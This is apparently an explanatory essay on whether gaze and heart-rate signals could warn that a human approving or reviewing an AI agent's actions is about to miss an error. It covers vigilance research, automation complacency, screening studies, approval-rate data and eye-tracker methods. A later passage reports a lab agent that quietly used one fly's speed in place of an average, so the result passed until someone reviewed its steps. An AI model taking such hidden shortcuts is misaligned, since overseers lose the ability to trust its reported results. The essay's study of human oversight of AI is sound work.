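# Can gaze and heart-rate variability warn that a human overseer of AI is about to miss an error?

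## What vigilance research says about people who monitor

A person overseeing an AI system checks what it does and corrects its mistakes. Most of what the system does is right, so the overseer mostly waits for rare errors. Psychologists have studied this kind of work, which they call vigilance, since the 1940s. Their main finding is that people detect fewer of the rare events, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. This is called the vigilance decrement. Researchers can also infer something about a person's mental state from the eyes (gaze, blinks, pupil size) and from heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. They use both to gauge how hard drone pilots and other operators are working. The question is whether these signals could show that an overseer's attention is failing in time to prevent a missed error.

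An overseer might spend three hours approving the actions of a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Each time the agent proposes to edit a file, run a command or send a message, the overseer reads the proposal and clicks to approve it. Several hundred proposals have been fine. The next one would delete a folder that the customer still needs, but it looks much like forty harmless commands before it. Approving it would be an oversight error, an AI mistake that the overseer had the chance to catch and let through. A warning can help only if failing attention causes a measurable change in the eyes or heart before the click. Whether to expect such a change depends on why people miss things.

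### Mackworth's clock and the shape of the decline

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched, despite long training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen, which Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes as a plain white face with a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which Shalev says occurred twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour's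 rest between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reproduces curves from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75%, so misses rose by about two thirds, from 15 in a hundred to 25. In the other two, detection began around 70% and ended a little above 50%.

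Mackworth also tried ways of stopping the decline. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Another group watched the clock while expecting a telephone message. Waiting for it did not help, but when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Warning people that a "danger zone" with more signals was coming had no effect. A watcher who seems tired can therefore recover within moments of an interruption, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that attributes the decline to a depleted resource.

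The loss also comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that for stationary signals the loss is rapid, small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner judged that none of the studies was really acceptable by the criteria the analysis started from. Experimenters gave people too little practice, seldom established how visible the signal was to a fresh observer, and averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when most of the change happens. Later work also found that the loss starts early. The National Research Council puts at least half of the final loss in the first 15 minutes, and on very demanding tasks the decline can show within the first few minutes.

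Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of studies of military, medical, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance also dropped within 5 to 15 minutes. They add that the effect sizes (a partial eta squared often above 0.70) mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variance in performance. This claim is too strong, because partial eta squared leaves out the variance that other factors explain, including stable differences between people, and so doesn't measure a share of the total variance.

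For the overseer in hour three, all this suggests that the steep part of the curve is long past. A bodily signal that drifts slowly over three hours is probably following something other than the classic decrement. And a kitchen timer set to 20 minutes would already catch much of what the laboratory curve has to offer, so a sensor earns its place only by adding to what the clock on the wall gives for free. (Some researchers doubt that the decrement carries over to real work at all.)

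How much people miss depends partly on the event rate, meaning how often anything appears, whether target or not, and partly on how rare the targets are. When events come quickly, people detect targets less often and more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply over time, even when the share of events that are targets stays the same. People also catch a smaller proportion of targets when targets are rarer. This effect persists after training, in that people who trained with frequent targets later do better than people who trained with rare ones, however often targets appear afterwards. An overseer whose agent errs once in a thousand actions has trained with rare targets and so is at a disadvantage.

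### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A falling detection rate can hide quite different failures. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates two of them. Every item the overseer inspects leaves some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for real errors than for correct work, but with overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread, and expresses how well the person tells errors from correct work. The criterion is the amount of apparent wrongness the person requires before reporting an error. To compute d′, one takes the hit rate (the share of errors reported) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct items reported as errors), converts each to a position on the standard normal curve, z, and subtracts:

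d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Early in the watch, the overseer catches 90% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of good actions, so d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Later, the overseer catches 75% and objects to 1%, so d′ is 0.67 + 2.33, or about 3.0. In a batch of 1,000 actions with 20 errors, misses rise from two to five and false alarms fall from 49 to about ten. The overseer still discriminates equally well but is less willing to object. The usual index of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values, and it rises from about 0.2 to 0.8.

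Criterion shifts of this kind appear throughout most of the vigilance literature. Researchers have disagreed about whether sensitivity also falls since two teams applied signal detection theory in 1963 and got opposite answers. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman offered the best-known resolution in 1979. Participants listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to detect a tone in a burst of noise, which they could do from that sound alone. Others had to detect when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with their memory of the standard tone. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for people doing the memory task at the fast rate.

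In 1995 a larger analysis by See and colleagues made the pattern less clear. It pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with a median effect of about half a standard deviation. A faster pace made the loss much worse when people compared brightness or loudness with a remembered standard, but a slower pace did not reduce the loss in the same way when they compared symbols such as digits or letters with something held in memory. An overseer who checks a command against an instruction from an hour ago is doing a task closer to the symbolic one, although a shell command is very different from a single digit in a laboratory.

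In 2016, Thomson and colleagues challenged the idea that people lose sensitivity, at least for modern laboratory tasks. They argued that when someone almost never raises a false alarm, further caution can hardly reduce false alarms and shows up only as missed targets. The calculated d′ then falls even though the person discriminates as well as before. They asked people to spot names of four-legged animals and gave some of them lures, such as names of other animals. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had left out large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that a wholesale rejection goes too far. Low false-alarm rates can still mislead anyone who scores overseers. If an overseer wrongly rejects two good actions in 200, one more or one fewer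 changes the estimate of d′ noticeably.

Jerison and Pickett raised a further possibility in 1963, that the person was not attending at all. Such a lapse, a short period of inattention to the task, removes both hits and false alarms. Suppose that the overseer in the example works to the same standard as early on, but lapses on one action in six. Hits fall from 90% to 75%, as before, and false alarms from 5% to about 4%. The formula now gives a d′ of 2.4 and a stricter criterion, although neither sensitivity nor the criterion changed while the overseer was attending. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani fitted curves to responses at different signal strengths and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses together. When another team applied the method to a large existing data set, evidence for lapses replaced the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

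A warning system can easily record when an overseer looks away from the screen. It is harder to detect that an overseer is looking at the right line but thinking about something else. An overseer who reads every line properly but has come to expect no errors may look normal to any sensor.

### Why detection falls, and what the body should show

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous monitoring uses up. This fits people's reports that watching when nothing happens is hard work. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that it fits less well with how quickly vigilance declines and recovers. A supply that took half an hour to drain should not refill after a brief interruption such as a ringing telephone.

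Underload theories hold the opposite, that monotonous work gives the mind too little to do, so responding becomes automatic and attention goes elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. In experiments in the 1960s, people who watched complex displays with 6 to 36 sources showed little or no decrement over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. But adding complexity does not reliably help. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal.

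*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of mind wandering directly. In a ten-minute online task, 310 students pressed the spacebar for every digit except 3, which made up about 5% of the digits, and occasionally answered questions about where their attention had been. The task is a fair small-scale model of approving an agent's actions, because the mistake in both is to respond out of habit. From the first third of the task to the last, the students' accuracy score fell by about 7% and their ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the two rates of change had a correlation of −0.48), and their response times grew more erratic. The correlation doesn't establish that mind wandering caused the errors, because students who noticed a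 run of slips may well have reported being distracted as a result. Average mind wandering was also low, at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among students who said they were motivated and interested, mind wandering and erratic timing increased less, but the loss of accuracy was not reliably smaller.

Resource-control theory, which Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, falls between these views. In this theory, a person's total attentional capacity stays the same, but keeping it on the task takes executive control, the ability to hold to a goal and suppress competing thoughts. That control weakens over time, so more and more of the capacity goes to daydreaming.

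Sharpe and Tyndall argue that all three accounts miss a more basic problem, which is that everyone's attention fluctuates. Sensitivity to what one sees rises and falls several times a second, the brain networks active in mind wandering alternate with those active in tasks, and inhibitory nerve cells adapt and need to recover. Even elite soldiers and experienced meditators show fluctuations when researchers look closely. Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that no amount of training or willpower makes perfect vigilance possible. That is easy to accept, but fluctuations that are present from the first second cannot by themselves explain why people do worse in minute 30 than in minute one. The conclusion also doesn't establish how many minutes a person can monitor well, or rule out an overseer who catches 98% of errors all day. Sharpe and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 paper, where they call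 the existence of a hard ceiling an open empirical question and allow that any limit is probably graded and dependent on context.

Another explanation, which deserves more attention than it gets, is that people may start a watch expecting too many targets and then adjust. Craig re-examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found that observers tend to report more targets than there are at first, then bring their reports into line with the true rate as they learn it. This explanation is the most troublesome for sensor-based warnings, because much of the fall in hits would be sensible adaptation by someone who is wide awake.

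Psychologists built these theories on detection scores, so we can only infer what each implies for the body. As a rough rule with many exceptions, mental effort widens the pupil and lowers HRV, while drowsiness makes blinks longer. The table applies this rule to each theory.

| If detection falls because of... | the eyes should show... | and the heart... |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | wide pupils early on, then weaker pupil responses to each new item | low HRV from the start, as in other effortful work |
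| Underload | smaller pupils, longer blinks, gaze that strays or follows a routine path | HRV drifting up towards resting values |
| Failing executive control | fairly steady averages with growing variability; fixations (pauses of the eye) that no longer match what needs reading | little change on average |
| A fixed biological limit | brief dips from the first minute, in keen and bored people alike | nothing clear, since HRV needs many beats to compute |
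| Adjustment to rare targets | nothing in particular | nothing in particular |

Depletion and underload should change HRV in opposite directions. A designer who sets an alarm for falling HRV therefore favors one explanation over the other, perhaps without noticing. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will prove sufficient. They think several of these processes operate together, to different degrees in different situations. If they are right, the same overseer could need different alarms at different times.

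### Workload, fatigue, sleepiness and complacency

Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up at a given moment. It can double when a difficult command appears and drop back once the overseer has dealt with it. Mental fatigue builds up more slowly, through sustained effort or monotony, and can set in by mid-afternoon even in someone who slept well. Sleepiness here means the kind that comes from lost sleep. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance rather than a state of the person, and any of these states might contribute to it or be absent when it happens.

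Researchers often use one kind of vigilance as a stand-in for another. Luna and colleagues distinguish arousal vigilance, the readiness to react quickly to something obvious, from executive vigilance, the ability to pick out a rare and subtle event. An overseer mostly needs executive vigilance. The psychomotor vigilance task, a common test in which people stop a timer as soon as it starts running, was designed to detect the effects of sleep loss, which it does very well. But if an eye measure tracks slow reactions in sleepy people, that is evidence that it measures arousal vigilance, not executive vigilance.

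Workload is also an unreliable guide to vigilance. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019) note in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* that both excessive load and monotony impair performance. A low workload reading could therefore come from an overseer who is comfortably in control or from one whose mind has wandered. A high reading may come from someone who is struggling or from someone giving a suspicious command the scrutiny it needs, which an alarm would interrupt.

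Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after the system has performed well. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An overseer can be complacent without being tired, sleepy or overloaded.

### Experiments on monitoring automation

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design of the standard demonstration. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator. They steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions, which occurred sixteen times every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds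 to notice the straying pointer and press a key. The experimenters told the participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

For half the participants, the machine caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two levels of reliability every ten minutes. The reasoning was that people who use a machine that behaves consistently form an opinion of it early and stop revising it.

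The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in all eleven later blocks. People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the failures, while the detection rate stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether that constant reliability was high or low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

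Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the full work, two experiments with 40 participants in four half-hour sessions. The groups clearly separated at about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, detection was very efficient and the pattern of reliability no longer mattered. This kind of complacency seems to occur only when people have another task. That fits a choice about where to direct attention better than it fits mental exhaustion, and an overseer who answers email between approvals is making the same choice.

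The 1992 results also give the best reason to distinguish workload from vigilance. Both groups had the same tasks, and they steered and managed fuel equally well, so the better monitors did not detect more failures by neglecting their other tasks. No one recorded pupils or heartbeats, but a measure of task demands alone would presumably have been similar for both groups, even though one missed far more failures. A record of how often people looked at the gauges might have shown a difference between the groups.

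These failures were frequent by the standards of a good AI system. Even the more reliable automation left the human two malfunctions to catch every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still limit performance when automation was between 99% and 100% reliable. Sharpe and colleagues likewise expect people who oversee AI to be less prepared for its errors the more reliable it is. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested rarer failures, using automation that failed only once in a session. People with other tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

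## How an AI oversight post differs from a laboratory watch

Mackworth's pointer moved every second whether or not anyone was looking, so a participant who glanced away at the wrong moment missed the signal for good. A software agent that needs permission to delete a folder stops until somebody answers, so the overseer can step away, come back and read the command twice. Differences like this determine how much of the laboratory evidence applies and what a sensor would have to detect, so it makes sense to describe the post before fitting one.

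### Three posts compared

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and divides it into layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight deals with aggregates, as when a developer sees a model's accuracy drift and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A warning based on gaze or heart-rate variability belongs in real-time oversight, because a few minutes of poor attention there can let an error through, whereas someone reviewing a month of statistics can check them again the next day.

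Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which a human must recognise that an output is inadequate.

A person who approves a coding agent's actions is checking for errors one action at a time. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked by default for approval of every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The approver is usually the person who wanted the work done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that users pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step towards it is safe. Refusing a request delays their own work, which gives them a reason to approve it that a participant in a vigilance experiment doesn't have.

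This post is changing quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action. If it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

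Code review is slower than a laboratory watch. A reviewer reads a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project, then comments on it, asks for revisions or approves it. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, collected 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of AI-written pull requests over 207 days, an average of about one a week for each reviewer.

Supervising a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, can mean two different jobs. A safety operator who sits in the car has the job closest to Mackworth's laboratory watch. The operator must watch the road continuously but rarely needs to act, and at 50 km/h the car travels 28 metres during a two-second lapse. Staff in a remote centre may instead handle handovers, answering requests from cars that have stopped and need advice. The request gets their attention, and the hard part is making sense of an unfamiliar junction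 quickly. Remote staff never receive requests about errors that the car's software fails to recognise.

| | Laboratory watch | Approving an agent's actions | Reviewing AI-written code | Supervising a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | one a second on Mackworth's clock | up to hundreds of requests a day | about one a week per reviewer | continuous in the car, occasional requests in a remote centre |
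| Error rate | about 1 in 100 | unknown; users refuse about 3% | unknown; reviewers approve about a third of the time | very low |
| Who sets the pace | the apparatus | the overseer, while the agent stands idle | the reviewer | traffic, or partly the overseer in a remote centre |
| Interruptions | none | constant, since each request is one | frequent and mostly harmless | few, and dangerous in the car |
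| Feedback | usually none | late or never | tests, replies, later bug reports | quick if the car visibly errs |
| Expertise | a little practice | novice to expert | usually high | training for this job |
| Time to judge one item | about a second | seconds to minutes | minutes to hours | a second or two in the car, longer remotely |

The robotaxi column and the rows on interruptions, feedback and expertise are judgments based on how the work is organized. Anyone building a warning system should replace them with measurements from the actual post.

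The text in the last row can be surprisingly long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. With that much to read, overseers check only a sample, and much of what they miss is in the parts they chose to skip.

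Self-pacing also changes the consequences of a lapse in attention. In the clock test, a person whose mind wanders misses any signal that appears in the meantime. In an approval queue, a lapse does no harm until the person clicks. A warning system for such a post therefore needs to assess the overseer's attention only in the seconds between the appearance of a request and the answer, which the software can time exactly. The in-car operator's work has no such defined interval.

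### What approval rates show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That doesn't follow from the rate alone, because a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. So users do push back on large, readable items, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

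The company also ran a more direct test, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

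Testers detected fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which looks like a vigilance curve, but most of the loss was present from the start. They missed about 83% of the commands while they were still fresh. A perfect warning that restored every late-session tester to their early performance would raise detection from 5% to 17%.

The decline is hard to interpret too. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was randomized. Testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can compute d′ or tell a stricter criterion from a lapse in attention. The testers were paid to work on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose, so the catch rate is probably too low. Anthropic also has a commercial interest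 in agents that run without stopping.

Figures from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

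### Whether the decrement exists at work

In a 1987 paper, the human-factors researcher Robert Mackie asked whether vigilance research was ready for countermeasures, and doubted that designers could learn much about operational jobs from laboratory findings. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, goes further and suggests that psychologists partly created the decline in vigilance they study. Hancock calls it "iatrogenic", the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. On this view, performance falls because people are forced to monitor, not because their capacity shrinks. If that is right, the obvious remedy is to change the job, and a device that detects inattention treats only a symptom.

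By contrast, the review that Sharpe and colleagues cite found early drops in military, medical and other work. The wartime radar evidence also came from a workplace. A 1944 Royal Air Force report put the drop at 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and 45 for those searching for aircraft. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that the report gave few details of its methods and did not say how many operators it covered. They counted 608 studies of the decrement in Medline and only four in real working conditions. The count of four is a little low because it omits at least one airport study, but studies in real working conditions are still rare.

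Breast screening has supplied by far the largest samples. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), normally in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers are least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. To test a remedy, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read in either the same order or opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres.

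Case order made no significant difference, with cancer found in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which just excludes the 0.05-point increase (one extra cancer per 2,000 women) the team had expected from earlier data. The result is limited because in most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and because the median batch held only 35 cases, about 20 minutes' work for a typical reader.

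In a 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treated batches of cases as one session if the reader took no 20-minute pause between them, and followed performance over up to 200 cases. From the start of a session to the 200th case, the share of women whom readers called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, d′ held steady and the criterion became stricter. The same trends appeared when readers saw the cases in reverse order, so a run of easier cases late in the session can't explain them.

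The authors conclude that these experts show no vigilance decrement, but their estimates do not rule one out. Every five further cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by an estimated 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, had already found a small decline in cancer detection in Norway, using 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. Of the cancers that at least one of the two readers caught, each reader caught an estimated 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch, 85.9% at the 150th and 84.8% at the 200th. Cancers detected per 1,000 readings fell 10%, from 4.0 at the tenth case to 3.6 at the 200th. False alarms also fell, and readers sped up. The 10% fall in Norway is close to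 the estimated 8% in England, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat the two results as partly in conflict. Neither country's data show whether the readers' attention failed. Readers in both countries became quicker and less willing to raise an alarm, which could be fatigue or a reasonable response to seeing a hundred healthy women in a row.

Neither a change of setting nor expertise eliminates the decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies of people reading medical images, each with 8 to 22 participants. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary, detection fell over sets of 60 to 100 chest X-rays, bone X-rays and CT scans, but not over shorter sets of mammograms.

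Airport baggage screening is closer to an AI approval queue, because screeners make thousands of quick decisions about items that are nearly all harmless. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others stopped after about 20 minutes. Over four months the two groups inspected 436,512 images, spending under four seconds on each on average. Software added pictures of weapons and other threats to the images of some real bags, so the researchers knew which of these threats the screeners missed. The groups caught 85.5% and 85.7% of them.

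Within the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when images came quickly. Screeners then traded accuracy for speed. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. Above 5.4 images a minute, screeners' hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. When images came more slowly, it stayed level.

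The four-month study probably overstates how well people perform in long sessions. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the data from minute 50 come from people who felt able to continue. They also learned immediately whether they had caught a planted threat, feedback that few overseers of AI get. Stable differences between screeners and between their sessions explained far more of the variation in hit rate than time, workload, date and time of day together, so choosing the right overseer may matter more than noticing when that person tires.

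These studies support much of the critics' case. The performance of experienced people who control their own pace declines little over an hour or so. But it does decline when items come fast, so the effect isn't just an artefact of Mackworth's clock.

Someone who approves an AI agent's commands can set their own pace, as a breast-screening reader can, but the two jobs have little else in common. Each reader examines at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, faces regular audits, has a colleague who reads every case again, and has no other task on the screen, none of which is true of the approver. An approver with four agents running at once may not even control the pace, because every minute of careful reading leaves another agent idle. That work is probably more like screening bags in a busy baggage lane.

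### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Reviewers' habits can also slacken over months. Yu and colleagues looked for this in public reviews of code that five AI agents had submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had handled at least ten such submissions. They split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and found that the approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier period to 36.6% in the later one. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

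The researchers had expected reviewers' language to deteriorate before their decisions did, which would have made comments an early warning. They measured variety of vocabulary, the unpredictability of the words, references to specific code, and requests for concrete changes. None of the four declined, and comment length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last. In a test of which series helped to predict the other, changes in approval came before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so a monitor built on these measures would have given its warning too late, if at all.

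Yu and colleagues detected a change when they converted comments into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Each reviewer's later comments lay further from the earlier ones than random shuffling would produce. They then trained a classifier to recognise comments from the later half. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while answering "later" every time scored 0.71. They call this usable, but the margin is thin. The shuffling also makes change too easy to find, because comments on the same pull request resemble one another and shuffling scatters them across both halves. The real halves would therefore differ more than the shuffled ones even if a reviewer's habits never changed.

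The rise in approvals looks real, but its cause is unclear. Approvals of human-written code did not rise over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. They may have become complacent about agents, the agents may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which submissions to trust. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the defects in approved code, which the data set lacks. Whatever the cause, bodily signals are poorly suited to detecting a change this slow, because a warning that compares reviewers with their own recent readings would have a baseline that shifts as their habits do.

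### Four routes to an oversight error

Suppose an overseer has approved the deletion of a folder that a customer still needs. Whether a sensor could have helped depends on how the mistake happened.

An overseer may approve a request without looking at it, for example by pressing a key out of habit while reading email in another window. An eye tracker can detect this directly, before the keystroke takes effect, and can also detect closed eyes. This requires no theory of attention because the tracker simply records where the eyes were.

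The overseer may also have looked without noticing. Their eyes passed over the folder's name, but it didn't register because their mind was elsewhere or the previous forty commands had looked the same. Pupil size, blinks and fixation patterns could add information here that no screen recording contains, and HRV might help if the inattention comes with drowsiness. This is also the hardest case, because a wide-awake person who expects nothing to be wrong can still overlook an error.

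An overseer can also notice something without understanding it, which is a different failure. The overseer reads the folder's name but doesn't know that another team uses it. Passi and Singh give a subtler example from a computational biology laboratory where agents analyse the movements of flies. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. This is a silent defect, which passes the visible checks and is found only by inspection, reasoning or further tests. A researcher could study the plot with full attention and still accept it. Someone who is puzzled may reread and show signs of effort, but so may someone who is doing the job well, and a person who confidently misunderstands probably shows no such signs.

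Finally, the overseer may have chosen not to check. In the same laboratory, an agent that should have averaged the speeds of all the flies used the speed of just one. The scientists at first counted the task as a success because the result happened to fall within the permitted range, and they discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. By Anthropic's count, 62% of coding-agent users have at some time switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. These users may be rested and alert, and may have good reason to rely on the tool. If the agent never asks for permission, there is nothing to measure. If it does ask, a gaze record can show that the user approved the request without reading it, but HRV can't distinguish that user's calm from the calm of an overseer who has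 checked everything.

An eye tracker therefore has two uses. It records what the person read, which can reveal the simplest kind of inattention and some decisions not to check. It can also help gauge mental state, alongside HRV, which is mainly useful when people look at an error without noticing it. The value of this second use depends on how many errors at a given post are missed that way, which approval figures don't show. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, but the published results don't include where they were looking or how long they took to answer. Response times alone would have identified those who clicked faster than anyone can read.

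## Measuring gaze, blinks and pupils

Eye trackers on the testers' desks could have recorded which words of the dangerous command each tester looked at before approving it, along with their blinks and pupil size. The reliability of these records depends on how the equipment produces them.

### From camera images to fixations

Most trackers film the eye under invisible infrared light, which leaves a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves in the image but the reflection stays almost still, so the offset between them indicates where the eye is pointing. The person first looks at a few dots, usually five or nine, in known positions on the screen. Software uses those readings to fit a formula that converts the offset into a screen position, then applies it to every later image. The output is a list of gaze points, each with a time,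 a position and usually a pupil size.

The software then sorts the gaze points into fixations, when the eye rests and takes in detail, and saccades, when it jumps and takes in almost none. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, counted successive gaze points as a fixation if they stayed within a radius of 50 pixels for at least 30 milliseconds. Their tracker took 250 readings a second, so eight in a row were enough to make a fixation. Other researchers sort by speed. Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016), in *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, set thresholds of 30 degrees per second for the eye's speed and 8,000 degrees per second squared for its acceleration. They classed movements above these thresholds as saccades and the steady stretches between saccades as fixations.

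Two studies that report "fixation length" may have measured different things if they used different thresholds. Gartenberg and colleagues call their rule liberal, and many researchers require a fixation to last at least 100 milliseconds. The rule suited their task because participants had to look at two letters at least 17 degrees apart. On a 27-inch screen, a circle with a 50-pixel radius covers about five lines of code, so the same rule would merge glances at neighbouring lines.

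The type of tracker limits what anyone can measure. The error figures in this table are rules of thumb for good conditions, so anyone installing a tracker at an overseer's workstation should check them there.

| | Desk-mounted tracker | Tracking glasses | Ordinary webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 60 to 1,000 | roughly 50 to 200 | about 30 |
| Typical error | 0.5 to 1 degree | about 1 degree, more if the frame slips | several degrees |
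| The same error in lines of code | one or two | two or more | often seven or so |
| What it loses | gaze when the person leans or turns away | the place on the page, unless software matches the scene video to the screen | the exact line, saccade speed, usable pupil size |

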